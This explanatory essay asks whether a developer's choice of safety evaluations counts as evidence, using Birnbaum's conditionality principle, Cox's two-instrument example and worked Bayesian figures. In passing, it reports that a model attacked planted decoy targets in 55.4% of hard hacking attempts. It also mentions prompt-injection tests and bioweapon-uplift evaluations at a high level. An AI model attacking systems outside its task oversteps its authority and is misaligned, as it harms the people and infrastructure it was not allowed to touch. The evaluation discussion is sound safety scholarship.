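# Is a developer's choice of safety evaluations evidence? The conditionality principle and AI safety reports

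## What a safety report tells its reader, and what the developer chose

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous capability or behaves harmfully. Some evaluations are question sets that a computer can mark. In others, experts interact with the model and try to get dangerous help from it. Companies that develop the most capable models run many such tests around each release and publish results in a safety report, which they usually call a system card or model card.

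The developer picks most of the tests, so a reader who sees a reassuring result learns both how the model did and which test the developer chose. It is not obvious whether that choice should count as evidence about the model. The statistician Allan Birnbaum gave a well-known answer to a general version of this question, the conditionality principle: when chance decides which experiment to run, only the experiment actually run bears on the conclusion. Developers do not normally choose their evaluations by chance, which makes the principle hard to apply to safety reports.

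### Safety reports and their readers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than two hundred pages long. In one test in its biology section, Mythos 5.1 had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and get past DNA-synthesis companies' order checks. To reach the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern, the model had to meet all five marking criteria for all ten viruses. It met all five for one virus. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87.

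Here, a pass means a result that shows no sign of the danger in question. When a test gives a score, someone has to choose the passing threshold, and in this case Anthropic chose it. By those thresholds the model passed the DNA test and failed both virology tasks, and Anthropic concluded that it may be able to give people with basic technical training significant help towards a known biological weapon. So a safety report can contain many bad results, and the problem of choice arises even when it does.

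Anthropic ran most of these evaluations in-house, with outside evaluators testing some versions of the model. The people who rely on the results are mostly outside the company. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) say that publishing reports builds public trust by supplying evidence for safety claims, and lets third parties scrutinise the methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, lists policymakers, regulators, other companies and individual consumers as part of the audience. Few of them could repeat the tests. The guide advises evaluators to withhold data that would help someone build a weapon, and to keep back part of any question set so that later models do not train on the answers. It also asks evaluators to disclose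 their relationship with the developer, which for an in-house test means disclosing that the developer is the evaluator.

The law now requires some of this reporting. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results no later than when they deploy a model. They can do this in a system card. The section does not specify any tests, and it covers the assessments that developers conduct under frameworks they write themselves. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, developers who sign the EU's voluntary code also give a model report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose AI, before they put a model on the market.

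### Three choices behind a published result

A developer makes three separate choices before it reports that a model "passed": which evaluations to run, when to stop testing or test again, and which results to publish.

Developers consider both cost and expected usefulness when they choose which tests to run. For some models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic leaves out uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. It does this because it considers the trials unlikely to change the risk assessment. That is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it also means that the developer already has an opinion about the model when it decides what to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a different reason for retiring two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that the model reads).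 Recent models had saturated these tests, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguished between them.

Questions about stopping and repeating arise because developers rarely test a model just once. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots, copies of the model from different points in its training, and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, such as a given amount of training computation. Developers also revise the tests themselves. OpenAI repeatedly revised one evaluation, in which an agent comes across a message board full of improper instructions, to provoke the bad behaviour. Such revisions make the test harder to pass. If a developer instead kept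 revising a test until the model passed, a reader who saw only the final version and score might not be able to tell the difference.

Developers also choose which results to publish. OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it would soon stop publishing results for an older set of harmful requests, which its recent models handled almost perfectly, and would publish results for a harder set instead. Readers can't tell from such an announcement whether the company will keep running the old set privately. Anthropic doubts that its DNA test still measures anything meaningful and plans to drop it from future cards, but published the result this time "for completeness". The California statute lets developers redact their documents for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what kind of thing they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit.

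The three choices differ in what the developer knows when it makes them. It picks a test before seeing that test's result, though perhaps after seeing other results or using the model informally. It has some of the results when it decides whether to continue testing, and it can have all of them when it decides what to publish. The developer can therefore withhold a score because it is bad, but if it skips a test to avoid a bad score, it can only be acting on the score it expects.

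The same point separates an evaluation that the developer never ran from one that it ran but did not publish. An outsider can't tell which happened, because both leave a gap in the report. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version for complex tasks, but the system card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) looked for public safety results on Pro and found none. They allowed that OpenAI might have tested it internally, but said they would bet significant money that it had not run a suite as thorough as the one for Thinking. They later added that Pro was probably the same underlying model using more computation to answer. That would be an innocent reason to skip the tests, but it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped them.

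A developer can close this kind of gap with a sentence saying whether it ran the test. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI stated that it "did not rerun these evaluations" in the pro setting because it regarded the results for the ordinary thinking model as "strong proxies". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* takes the same general approach, with separate tests of the Pro version where the company judged that the setting could materially change the risk. Readers may disagree with that judgement, but they know what it was. Whether the test was run matters because a developer that ran it and left out the result knew the score when it made that decision. If nobody ran the test, there is no failing score to hide, and the open question is why the developer didn't run it.

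### What a pass is worth

The evaluation is meant to provide evidence about whether the model has the dangerous capability. Let θ (theta) stand for this unknown fact, which statisticians call a parameter. It has only two possible values, "dangerous" and "not dangerous".

The likelihood is the probability of the result that occurred, treated as a function of θ. Suppose a dangerous model would pass some test 10% of the time and a harmless one 95% of the time. After a pass, the likelihood is 0.10 for "dangerous" and 0.95 for "not dangerous". Each number is the probability of a pass if θ has that value, not the probability that θ has that value, so the two need not add up to one.

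Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. A ratio below one is evidence against danger, a ratio above one is evidence for it, and a ratio of exactly one leaves the reader's estimate unchanged. A pass on a saturated test has a ratio close to one, because nearly every model passes, whether or not it is dangerous.

To use the ratio, a reader needs an opinion from before the test, in the form of odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, which is 0.25, or one to four. Bayes's rule then takes a single multiplication:

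odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a developer has a new model and two tests for the same dangerous capability. Before seeing any result, the reader puts the probability that the model has the capability at 20%. If the model has it, Test A detects it 90% of the time and Test B 40% of the time. Each test gives a false alarm on 5% of models that lack it.

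| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the model is dangerous | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a pass if it is not | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105 | 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63 |
| Odds of danger after a pass (before: 0.25) | 0.026 | 0.158 |
| Probability of danger after a pass (before: 20%) | 2.6% | 13.6% |

Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 have the capability and 800 do not. If all of them took test A, 20 dangerous models and 760 harmless ones would pass, so 20 of the 780 passes would be wrong. On test B, 120 dangerous models would pass along with the same 760 harmless ones. A pass on A therefore lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 3%, whereas a pass on B lowers it only to about 14%. The tests differ much less when the model fails. A failure would raise the probability of danger to 82% on A,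 with a likelihood ratio of 18, and to 67% on B, with a likelihood ratio of 8.

A model that passes A could still be dangerous, and developers acknowledge this about their own tests. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very hard hacking problems and planted decoy targets in the surrounding test equipment to see whether the model would cheat by attacking them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of attempts at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI warned that Astra's result did not establish that it would respect every boundary in real-world settings. A model that would overstep its authority elsewhere still has some chance of passing this test, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is above zero.

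Pairs of tests like A and B are easy to find in practice. Reed and colleagues, comparing developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, describe two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version had missed an improvement in a capability that matters for biological weapons. Reed and colleagues also note that SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder version only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI is unlikely to have ignored published advice. A reader who knows this will judge OpenAI's choice differently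 from one who knows only the scores.

### "Passed test B"

Suppose the developer's report has one relevant result, that the model passed test B. To isolate the choice of test, suppose also that the developer ran B once, did not run test A, and would have published B's result either way. The reader knows how good both tests are and that A was available. Should the developer's choice of B affect what the reader concludes about the model's safety?

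One reader multiplies prior odds of 0.25 by the likelihood ratio of 0.63, which gives odds of about 0.16, or a probability of 13.6%, and makes no further adjustment. The ratio already reflects that B is a weak test, so marking the developer down for choosing it would count the same weakness twice.

Another reader accepts the 0.63 but asks why the developer did not run A. Perhaps A needs a laboratory that was busy until the spring, or the staff chose by tossing a coin. Perhaps an engineer had used the model for weeks and, from what they saw, expected it to fail A. The published line would be the same in every case. But if developers with dangerous models choose B more often than developers with harmless ones, the choice of B has its own likelihood ratio, which is above 1, and 13.6% is too low.

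## Ancillary statistics and the conditionality principle

If the staff chose test B by tossing a coin, the reader who stopped at 13.6% was right. A coin lands heads just as often for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, so the toss is no evidence about the model. But the toss determines whether the model faced a strong or a weak test, which a reader needs to know to interpret the pass. Statisticians call such an observation an ancillary statistic.

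### What an ancillary statistic is for

A statistic is any quantity calculated from the data. It is ancillary if its distribution does not depend on θ, so that each possible value has the same probability whether or not the model is dangerous. The British statistician R. A. Fisher introduced the term in 1925. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), he explained that ancillary statistics give no information about the parameter by themselves but "tell us how good an estimate we have made of it". He compared them to sample size. The number of people a pollster interviewed doesn't show which candidate is ahead, but a poll of 1,000 people deserves more trust than a poll of 50.

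Conditioning on a statistic means calculating probabilities using only the cases in which it takes the observed value. *Ancillary Statistics* (Ghosh, Reid and Fraser, 2010) attributes to Fisher two closely related arguments for conditioning on ancillaries. One is that a result should be compared with the relevant subset of possible results, meaning those like it in quality. The other is that an estimate on its own can lose some of the information in the data, and the ancillary recovers it.

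Philip Dawid's commentary in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu*, edited by DasGupta (2011), gives a simple example. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and takes 10 observations if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. The toss has nothing to do with the parameter, but anyone judging the result's precision should ask how many observations the experimenter took.

### Two instruments and two laboratories

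The best-known argument for conditioning comes from *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958). In the usual retelling, a coin toss determines which of two instruments an experimenter will use to measure an unknown number θ. Both instruments are right on average, but one has much larger random errors. The experimenter knows which instrument was selected.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 100 on the rough instrument and 1 on the precise one. The experimenter wants to know whether θ is zero or about 100, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when it is zero. The obvious method is to set each instrument's threshold so that its false-alarm rate is 5%. The experimenter could instead require only that the rate average 5% over the coin toss, and choose the pair of thresholds that detects a real effect most often. Cox worked out those thresholds approximately.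 With these standard deviations, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Rough instrument | Precise instrument | Average over the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate 5% limits:** report an effect above | 164 | 1.64 | |
| False alarms if θ = 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Detections if θ = 100 | 26% | almost 100% | 63% |
| **Joint 5% limit:** report an effect above | 128 | 5 | |
| False alarms if θ = 0 | 10% | almost 0% | 5% |
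| Detections if θ = 100 | 39% | almost 100% | 69% |

The experimenter detects more effects under the joint limit by allotting nearly all the permitted false alarms to the rough instrument. This is possible because the precise instrument can distinguish 0 from 100 with almost no errors.

Now suppose the coin toss selects the rough instrument, and it reads 140. With separate limits, the experimenter reports no effect. With the joint limit, the experimenter reports an effect and can truthfully add that the method has a false-alarm rate of 5%. But the rate for the rough instrument is 10%, and the 5% figure depends on the accuracy of the other instrument, which was not used. Cox considered that accuracy irrelevant to interpreting a reading known to come from the rough instrument, and concluded that the experimenter should use the separate limits.

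Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, give a version that needs no arithmetic. A scientist can send a substance to a laboratory in New York or one in California. They seem equally good, so the scientist tosses a coin, and it picks California. Berger and Wolpert think it is intuitively plain that the conclusion drawn from the results should not take into account that the coin might have picked New York.

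If the laboratories are equally good, averaging over them does little harm, since the average error rate is the same as each laboratory's own. The harm grows with the difference in quality. In *Ancillarity*, Lehmann and Scholz give the example of a task assigned by lot to one of two workers, where conditioning on who did the work matters most when one is much better than the other. Tests A and B, which detect the capability 90% and 40% of the time, are more like Cox's instruments than like the two laboratories.

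### Birnbaum's definitions

Birnbaum turned this intuition into a general principle in a 1962 paper, *On the Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Durbin (1970), in *On Birnbaum's Theorem on the Relation between Sufficiency, Conditionality and Likelihood*, quotes the definitions in full. Birnbaum wrote Ev(E, x) for the "evidential meaning" of getting the outcome x from the experiment E, and deliberately left open how to measure it. A mixture experiment is then any experiment that is mathematically equivalent to one with these two stages:

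1. The experimenter observes a value h of a random variable H "having a fixed and known distribution", which does not depend on unknown parameter values.
2. The experimenter carries out the corresponding component experiment, Eₕ, and gets an outcome xₕ.

The conditionality principle is that, for any such mixture E,

Ev(E, (Eₕ, xₕ)) = Ev(Eₕ, xₕ)

The left side is the evidence from the whole two-stage experiment, in which h determined that component Eₕ was run and the outcome was xₕ. Under the conditionality principle, this equals the right side, which is the evidence from running Eₕ alone, as if there had been no other option.

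The conditionality principle applies only if the probability of choosing each test in the first stage is the same for dangerous and harmless models. A fair coin meets this condition. So does a die that selects test A on a six and test B on anything else, because it selects the weak test more often but equally often for dangerous and harmless models. An engineer who picks B after weeks of using the model does not meet it, because the probability of picking B depends partly on whether the model is dangerous. Berger and Wolpert impose the same requirement when they compare results from different experiments, and they warn that an experimenter who chooses "on the basis of prior beliefs" might violate it.

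Berger and Wolpert also state a weaker version, the weak conditionality principle, which covers only the case of two experiments, each performed with probability one half. They credit the name to the statistician Debabrata Basu and the substance to Cox, since the principle formalizes the coin toss between laboratories. Almost everyone finds this version hard to reject, which is why statisticians reacted so strongly when Birnbaum used conditionality to derive the far more controversial likelihood principle.

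### A coin toss between test A and test B

The invented example from the previous section fits the weak version exactly. A developer tosses a fair coin to choose between test A and test B, runs the chosen test, and reports its name and result. If the developers of the same 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, all do this, about half the models take each test.

| | Test A | Test B | Both tests together |
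|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models tested | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Harmless models tested | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Harmless models that pass | 380 | 380 | 760 |
| Probability of danger after a pass | 2.6% | 13.6% | 8.4% |

The last column is for a reader who ignores which test the developer ran. Of the 830 models that pass, 70 are dangerous, or 8.4%. This would be the right answer if the report said only that a coin had picked the test and the model had passed. But this report names test B, so the reader can set aside the 390 models that passed A. Of the 440 that passed B, 60 are dangerous, or 13.6%. A reader who sticks with 8.4% underestimates the risk, because that figure partly reflects a better test that the developer never ran. If the coin had picked A, 8.4% would have been too high.

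The coin flip doesn't affect the likelihood ratio. If the model is dangerous, the probability that the coin picks B and the model then passes is 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.30. If the model is harmless, it is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. The 0.5 appears in both and cancels, so the ratio is 0.63, the same as if B had been the only test.

A biased coin gives the same ratio. If it picks B only one time in ten, the two probabilities are 0.06 and 0.095, and the probability of danger after a pass on B is still 13.6%. But the blended figure falls from 8.4% to 3.8%. Just because the developer used a different coin, a reader who relied on the blended figure would feel much safer about a model that had passed test B.

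### Chance in the laboratory and chance on paper

This example involves a real coin toss, but Birnbaum's definition also covers any experiment that is mathematically equivalent to a mixture. Lehmann and Scholz show that this includes any experiment with an ancillary statistic. One can generate the data in two steps, first drawing the statistic's value at random and then drawing the rest of the data from the distribution that goes with that value. The final data have the same distribution as in the original experiment, so one can describe the experiment as a mixture even if nobody made a random choice.

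In 1975 the statistician John Kalbfleisch proposed treating the two situations differently. An experimental ancillary is built into the way people ran the experiment, like the coin that picks an instrument. A mathematical ancillary arises only from the form of the probability formulas. Lehmann and Scholz object that one cannot tell the two kinds apart using the statistical model alone, because the model gives the same probabilities in both cases. This is a problem for a purely mathematical theory of evidence, but it matters less to the reader of a safety report, who wants to know how the developer chose the test and has no reason to disregard a documented coin toss just because it is missing from the equations.

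One reason to want such a distinction is a problem that Basu discovered: an experiment can have several ancillary statistics that compete with one another. Dawid describes an example from Basu (1964), in *Recovery of ancillary information*. Somebody throws a loaded die once. The unknown θ lies between 0 and 1, and the six faces have these probabilities:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
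| Probability × 12 | 1 − θ | 2 − θ | 3 − θ | 1 + θ | 2 + θ | 3 + θ |

If we group the faces into the pairs 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6, the θs cancel within each pair, so the pairs have probabilities of 2/12, 4/12 and 6/12 whatever θ is. Which pair came up is therefore ancillary. But we could equally well pair 1 with 6, 2 with 5 and 3 with 4, which gives each pair a probability of 4/12. There are six such pairings, and none can be divided more finely without making the probabilities depend on θ.

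Suppose the die shows a 1, and a statistician wants to say how often that would happen if θ were 0.2. It would happen in 40% of the throws that land on 1 or 4, but in 20% of the throws that land on 1 or 6. Conditioning was meant to identify the relevant comparison, but here there are several, with no clear reason to prefer one.

Evans (2026) argues in *Theory of Statistical Inference* that the conditionality principle is incomplete as a definition of equal evidence. If two things each carry the same evidence as a third, they should carry the same evidence as each other, just as two people who are each the same height as a third are the same height as each other. The principle equates the die throw with the throw conditioned on either pairing, but it does not directly equate the two conditioned throws.

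Statisticians have suggested several repairs. In 1971 Cox proposed choosing, among competing ancillaries, the one that best separates informative results from uninformative ones. Dawid finds this proposal and Kalbfleisch's either unconvincingly ad hoc or incomplete. Evans and Frangakis (2022), in *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence*, would allow conditioning only on "stable" ancillaries, which remain ancillary however one changes the distribution of any other ancillary. Basu's pairings fail this requirement. If someone altered the die so that the pairs 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6 came up equally often, but kept the odds within each pair, the probability of getting a 1 or a 6 would depend on θ. The rule often leaves nothing to condition on, as with this die.

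The coin toss between tests A and B has four possible outcomes, a pass or a failure on either test, and the only way to group them so that the groups' probabilities don't depend on θ is by which test the coin picked. With no competing ancillary, Cox's rule and the stability rule both give the common-sense answer. Lauritzen's *Ancillarity and Conditional Inference* uses a stricter definition, under which an ancillary must be part of the shortest summary of the data that keeps all the evidence about θ. The toss meets this definition too, because a pass on A and a pass on B have different likelihood ratios, so the summary must include which test was run.

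Competing ancillaries are also less of a problem for anyone who uses likelihood ratios, as Dawid points out. A roll of 1 has probability (1 − θ)/2 under one pairing and (1 − θ)/4 under the other, but under both it is twice as probable if θ is 0.2 as if θ is 0.6. The choice of ancillary matters to statisticians who want to report how often a method would go wrong.

### The frequentist objection

Many statisticians do want to report how often a procedure errs. Jerzy Neyman helped found the theory of judging tests by how often they raise false alarms and how often they miss real effects. In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956), he argued that no purely probabilistic theory of tests is possible without studying both kinds of error. These error probabilities describe how a procedure performs over many uses, not whether a particular result is misleading.

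A strict frequentist who takes this view can treat the coin toss as part of the procedure. Test A misses 10% of dangerous models and test B misses 60%, so tossing a coin to choose between them misses 35% on average. The strict frequentist reports 35% whichever test the coin picks, and can point out that conditioning can lower the chance of detecting a real effect. In Cox's example, using separate limits lowered that chance from 69% to 63%.

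Cox replied that the right calculation depends on what one wants to know. The average is appropriate for someone who needs a rule with particular long-run properties, although Cox doubted that these were very sensible properties to ask for. For someone who wants to know "what we can learn from the data that we have", it is "surely no good". Both questions arise in AI safety. A regulator deciding whether to let developers choose tests by coin flip should want to know that the policy would miss 35% of dangerous models. Someone reading a report on a single model that passed test B needs B's 60% miss rate rather than the average.

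In an example from Berger and Wolpert, each of two independent readings equals θ − 1 or θ + 1, with equal probability. If the readings differ, θ is halfway between them. If they agree, θ is either one above or one below their shared value, and the statistician guesses that it is one below. In the long run, this method finds θ 75% of the time. But anyone who has seen the readings knows whether the answer is certain or has a 50% chance of being right, so it would be strange to claim 75% confidence in both cases.

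One can accept this without giving up error rates. Cox's separate limits are a frequentist method, in which the experimenter conditions on the instrument and then controls false alarms for that instrument. The statistician Jack Kiefer developed a general theory along these lines in the 1970s. He required users to specify in advance which groups of results to condition on, and Berger and Wolpert explain that this is meant to stop people from conditioning only when it suits them. Otherwise, a developer could report a miss rate of 10% whenever the coin picked A and the average of 35% whenever it picked B. Each figure would be correct under some method of calculation, but a reader who took them at face value would underestimate how many dangerous models get through.

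Lehmann and Scholz raise a different difficulty, which concerns deliberately randomized experiments. Researchers often assign treatments or select samples at random so that they can base their calculations on the randomization. The outcome of the randomization is ancillary, so under the conditionality principle they would treat the arrangement they got as fixed, which defeats much of the purpose of randomizing. When a developer picks a test by lot, the lottery is still important even if the reader disregards it afterwards, because it guarantees that nobody's private opinion of the model influenced the choice.

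### Other evidence still counts

Conditioning on the coin removes only the test that wasn't picked from the reader's calculation. All other information about the model stays in. The principle of total evidence says that people should reason from everything relevant they know, and two of its best-known defenders are the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the statistician I. J. Good. The conditionality principle doesn't conflict with it, because an honest coin toss adds nothing to what the reader knows about θ.

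Berger and Wolpert explicitly allow Ev(E, x) to depend on other information, such as earlier opinions about θ, although Birnbaum's notation mentions only an experiment and its outcome. Cox separates what a set of data shows from what to do about it. Answering the first question by itself can be useful, but Cox thought it irrational to act without also considering all the relevant information and the consequences of a mistake.

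Suppose the coin picked B and the model passed, so the odds of danger are about 0.16. The reader later learns that outside testers got a worrying result from the same model, and that this result is three times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. If the two results are independent given θ, the reader multiplies the odds by three and gets 0.47, which is a probability of 32%. The conditionality principle gives no reason to ignore the outside testers' result, even though it was not part of the developer's experiment.

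The reader may also think that the developer should have run test A, or both tests, instead of tossing a coin. Berger and Wolpert separate this complaint from the interpretation of a result. One experiment can have a much better chance of producing useful information than another, which is a reason to prefer it beforehand, but this does not change what the other experiment's result means. A regulator could reprimand the developer for using a coin and still put the probability of danger at 13.6%.

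That would change if the regulator learned that no coin had been flipped and an engineer had picked B after seeing the model do something alarming. The conditionality principle would no longer apply, and the choice of B would itself be evidence of danger.

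## Birnbaum's theorem and what the dispute over it changes

When a coin toss decides which of two tests to run, a reader who applies the conditionality principle disregards the test that wasn't run. In 1962 Birnbaum argued that anyone who does this, and who also accepts a second principle that few statisticians questioned, must also disregard every result that the chosen test could have given but didn't. Significance levels and other error probabilities depend on those unseen results. If the argument is sound, conditioning on the coin toss might seem to lead to giving up error rates altogether, and a reader who wants to keep them might hesitate to condition.

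### Three harmful answers in twelve attempts

Bjørnstad (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, illustrates the theorem with two experiments that both end with 3 successes in 12 trials. For an AI example, suppose the trials are attempts to get a harmful answer from a model. Let θ, which can be anything from 0 to 1, be the probability that an attempt succeeds. Assume the attempts are independent and θ is the same for each. The developer's previous model gave a harmful answer half the time, and the developer hopes to show that the new one does so less often.

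One team of testers plans to make exactly 12 attempts and gets 3 harmful answers. Another team plans to stop at its third harmful answer, which comes on attempt 12. Any particular sequence of 3 harmful answers and 9 refusals has probability θ³(1 − θ)⁹, where θ is the probability that an attempt gets a harmful answer. The answers can come in 220 different orders under the first plan but only 55 under the second, because the last answer must be harmful.

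| | Exactly 12 attempts | Until the third harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 220 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ | 55 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ |
| Likelihood ratio, θ = 0.25 against θ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Results at least as good for the developer | 3 or fewer harmful answers | 12 or more attempts |
| Probability of such a result if θ = 0.5 | 7.3% | 3.3% |

One likelihood is four times the other at every value of θ. Statisticians call such likelihoods proportional, and the factor of four cancels in any likelihood ratio. The last row gives the significance level, the probability of doing at least this well if the new model is no better than the old one. At the customary 5% threshold, only the team that stopped at the third harmful answer can report a significant improvement, even though the two teams' transcripts could be identical. The significance levels differ because they depend on results that neither team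 got, such as a third harmful answer on attempt 15.

### Two principles and a coin

Birnbaum's other premise was the sufficiency principle. A statistic is sufficient if, once its value is known, the other details of the data have the same probabilities whatever θ is. When a team makes 12 attempts and 3 produce harmful answers, all 220 possible orders are equally likely for any θ, so the number of harmful answers is a sufficient statistic. Under this principle, two results of the same experiment carry the same evidence about θ if they share the value of a sufficient statistic. Durbin observes that one could then destroy the rest of the record without changing the evidence. Statisticians of most schools rely on this idea whenever they report a count instead of the full data.

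Under the likelihood principle, the likelihood of the observed data contains all the evidence an experiment gives about θ. Two results with proportional likelihoods therefore carry the same evidence, even if they come from different experiments. Gandenberger explains in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* that the sufficiency principle already implies this for two results of one experiment. To prove the full likelihood principle, Birnbaum combined two experiments into one by using a coin flip to choose which to perform.

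Let E₁ be the experiment with exactly 12 attempts, and let x be its result, 3 harmful answers. Let E₂ be the experiment that stops at the third harmful answer, and let y be its result, 12 attempts. Let M be the mixture experiment in which we flip a fair coin to choose whether to run E₁ or E₂. As before, Ev stands for the evidential meaning of a result.

1. By conditionality, getting x after the coin picks E₁ is the same evidence as getting x from E₁ alone: Ev(M, (E₁, x)) = Ev(E₁, x).
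2. By conditionality again, Ev(M, (E₂, y)) = Ev(E₂, y).
3. Within M, the coin halves both likelihoods, to 110 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ and 27.5 θ³(1 − θ)⁹. If one of these two results occurred, the probability that it was x is 110/137.5, or 80%, whatever θ is. So a summary that records "3 in 12" and leaves out the team's plan is sufficient. By the sufficiency principle, Ev(M, (E₁, x)) = Ev(M, (E₂, y)).

Together these equations give Ev(E₁, x) = Ev(E₂, y). The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods, so any two such results are equivalent as evidence, which is the likelihood principle. Birnbaum's mixture is hypothetical, so neither team has to toss a coin.

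If the evidence is the same in both cases, 7.3% and 3.3% can't both measure it. This is awkward for a frequentist who accepts both premises and also treats significance levels as evidence.

### Restricting the premises

Durbin saw a tension between the two premises. Under the sufficiency principle, evidence depends only on the minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that keeps all the evidence about θ. He thought it natural to condition only on what this summary includes. In the mixture M, the summary merges x and y into "3 in 12", so it omits which experiment was selected by the coin toss. Durbin's restriction therefore rules out steps 1 and 2, and the proof fails. He argued that the restriction was plausible and had this consequence, but he did not insist that statisticians adopt it.

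According to Gandenberger, the statistician L. J. Savage replied that the restriction makes conclusions depend on microscopic differences between experiments. Suppose a tiny change to E₂ made its likelihood not quite proportional to that of E₁. The minimal sufficient statistic would then have to include the result of the coin toss, and Durbin's rule would permit conditioning again. In this example, a frequentist's significance level could jump from 5.3%, the average over the coin toss, to 7.3% or 3.3%. Birnbaum instead objected that even Durbin's weaker principle implied too much of the likelihood principle to be compatible with standard methods.

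Kalbfleisch, who distinguished real chance from chance on paper, restricted the sufficiency principle instead. He would first condition on any real randomization, then apply sufficiency only to the experiment it selected. This blocks step 3, which applies sufficiency to a mixture. Gandenberger thinks a version of Savage's objection still applies, and Bjørnstad is convinced by Berger and Wolpert's arguments against the restriction. Dawid (2014) considers such restrictions logically sound but says the strategy "reeks of adhockery".

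Gandenberger's own proof is designed to avoid both restrictions. It uses conditionality for real chance devices, plus a principle about experiments done in one step or two. For example, a spinner might have four regions, two red and two blue, with the red regions known to fill half the circle. One can spin it once, or toss a fair coin to choose a colour and then spin a smaller spinner that has only the regions of that colour, in the same proportions. Each region has the same probability either way, so knowing which method was used wouldn't help anyone estimate the sizes of the regions. Gandenberger concludes that a result carries the same evidence under both methods.

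To see how this leads to the likelihood principle, let P be the probability of the observed result, which depends on θ. Imagine a one-step experiment with four outcomes:

| | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | ½P | ½(1 − P) | ½ |
| Bottom | ½(1 − P) | ½P | ½ |
| Total | ½ | ½ | 1 |

One way to generate these outcomes is to toss a coin for the row. The top row is then the original experiment, with the observed result on the left and everything else on the right. Another way is to toss a coin for the column. The left column is then a single yes-or-no trial in which "yes" has probability P. The top-left outcome must carry the same evidence as the observed result, and also the same evidence as "yes". Repeating this for the other experiment, with uneven weights to account for the factor of four, leads to the same yes-or-no trial. So x and y carry the same evidence.

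The proof never applies sufficiency to a mixture, so Kalbfleisch's restriction does not affect it. Gandenberger's full version also divides the table further, so Durbin's restriction blocks it only in unusual cases. In Gandenberger and Hennig's *U-PHIL* (2013), a pair of blog essays, the statistician Christian Hennig objected that one can construct the imaginary experiment only after seeing the result. A frequentist wants to know the error rates of the procedure the experimenter actually set up, and this construction discards that procedure.

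### Objections to the logic

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argues that Birnbaum left out a hypothesis. The proof links x to y through a chain of equivalences, but not every relation carries through a chain. For example, 2 shares a factor greater than 1 with 6, and 6 shares one with 3, but 2 and 3 share none. Anyone who accepted all such chains would have to treat all whole numbers above 1 as equivalent. Evans thinks a statistician can accept sufficiency and conditionality without accepting everything that chains of them imply. For someone who does accept the chains, conditionality alone is enough to prove the likelihood principle. Evans attributes this result to competing ancillaries, the problem Basu's loaded die illustrates.

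Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, answer that Birnbaum wrote his principles as equations. If every result has one evidential meaning, two results that each have the same meaning as a third must have the same meaning as each other, without any extra hypothesis. They add that sufficiency becomes redundant under the strong form of conditionality, but not under the weak form with a fair coin.

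This seems to describe correctly what Birnbaum proved. Evans's doubt makes more sense if it is about whether results have a single evidential meaning. As with Basu's die, conditioning on one competing ancillary rather than another can change the error rates but not the likelihood ratio, so whether the two analyses agree depends on how one measures evidence.

Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, raises a different objection, that the proof switches between two ways of analysing the same result. A frequentist who analyses the mixture M as a whole gives both x and y a significance level of 5.3%, so they match, as in step 3. But under conditionality, the frequentist must use the experiment that the team carried out, which gives 7.3% for x and 3.3% for y. These don't match, and the earlier match between the averages doesn't change that. Mayo concludes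 that one can accept both premises and still reject the likelihood principle.

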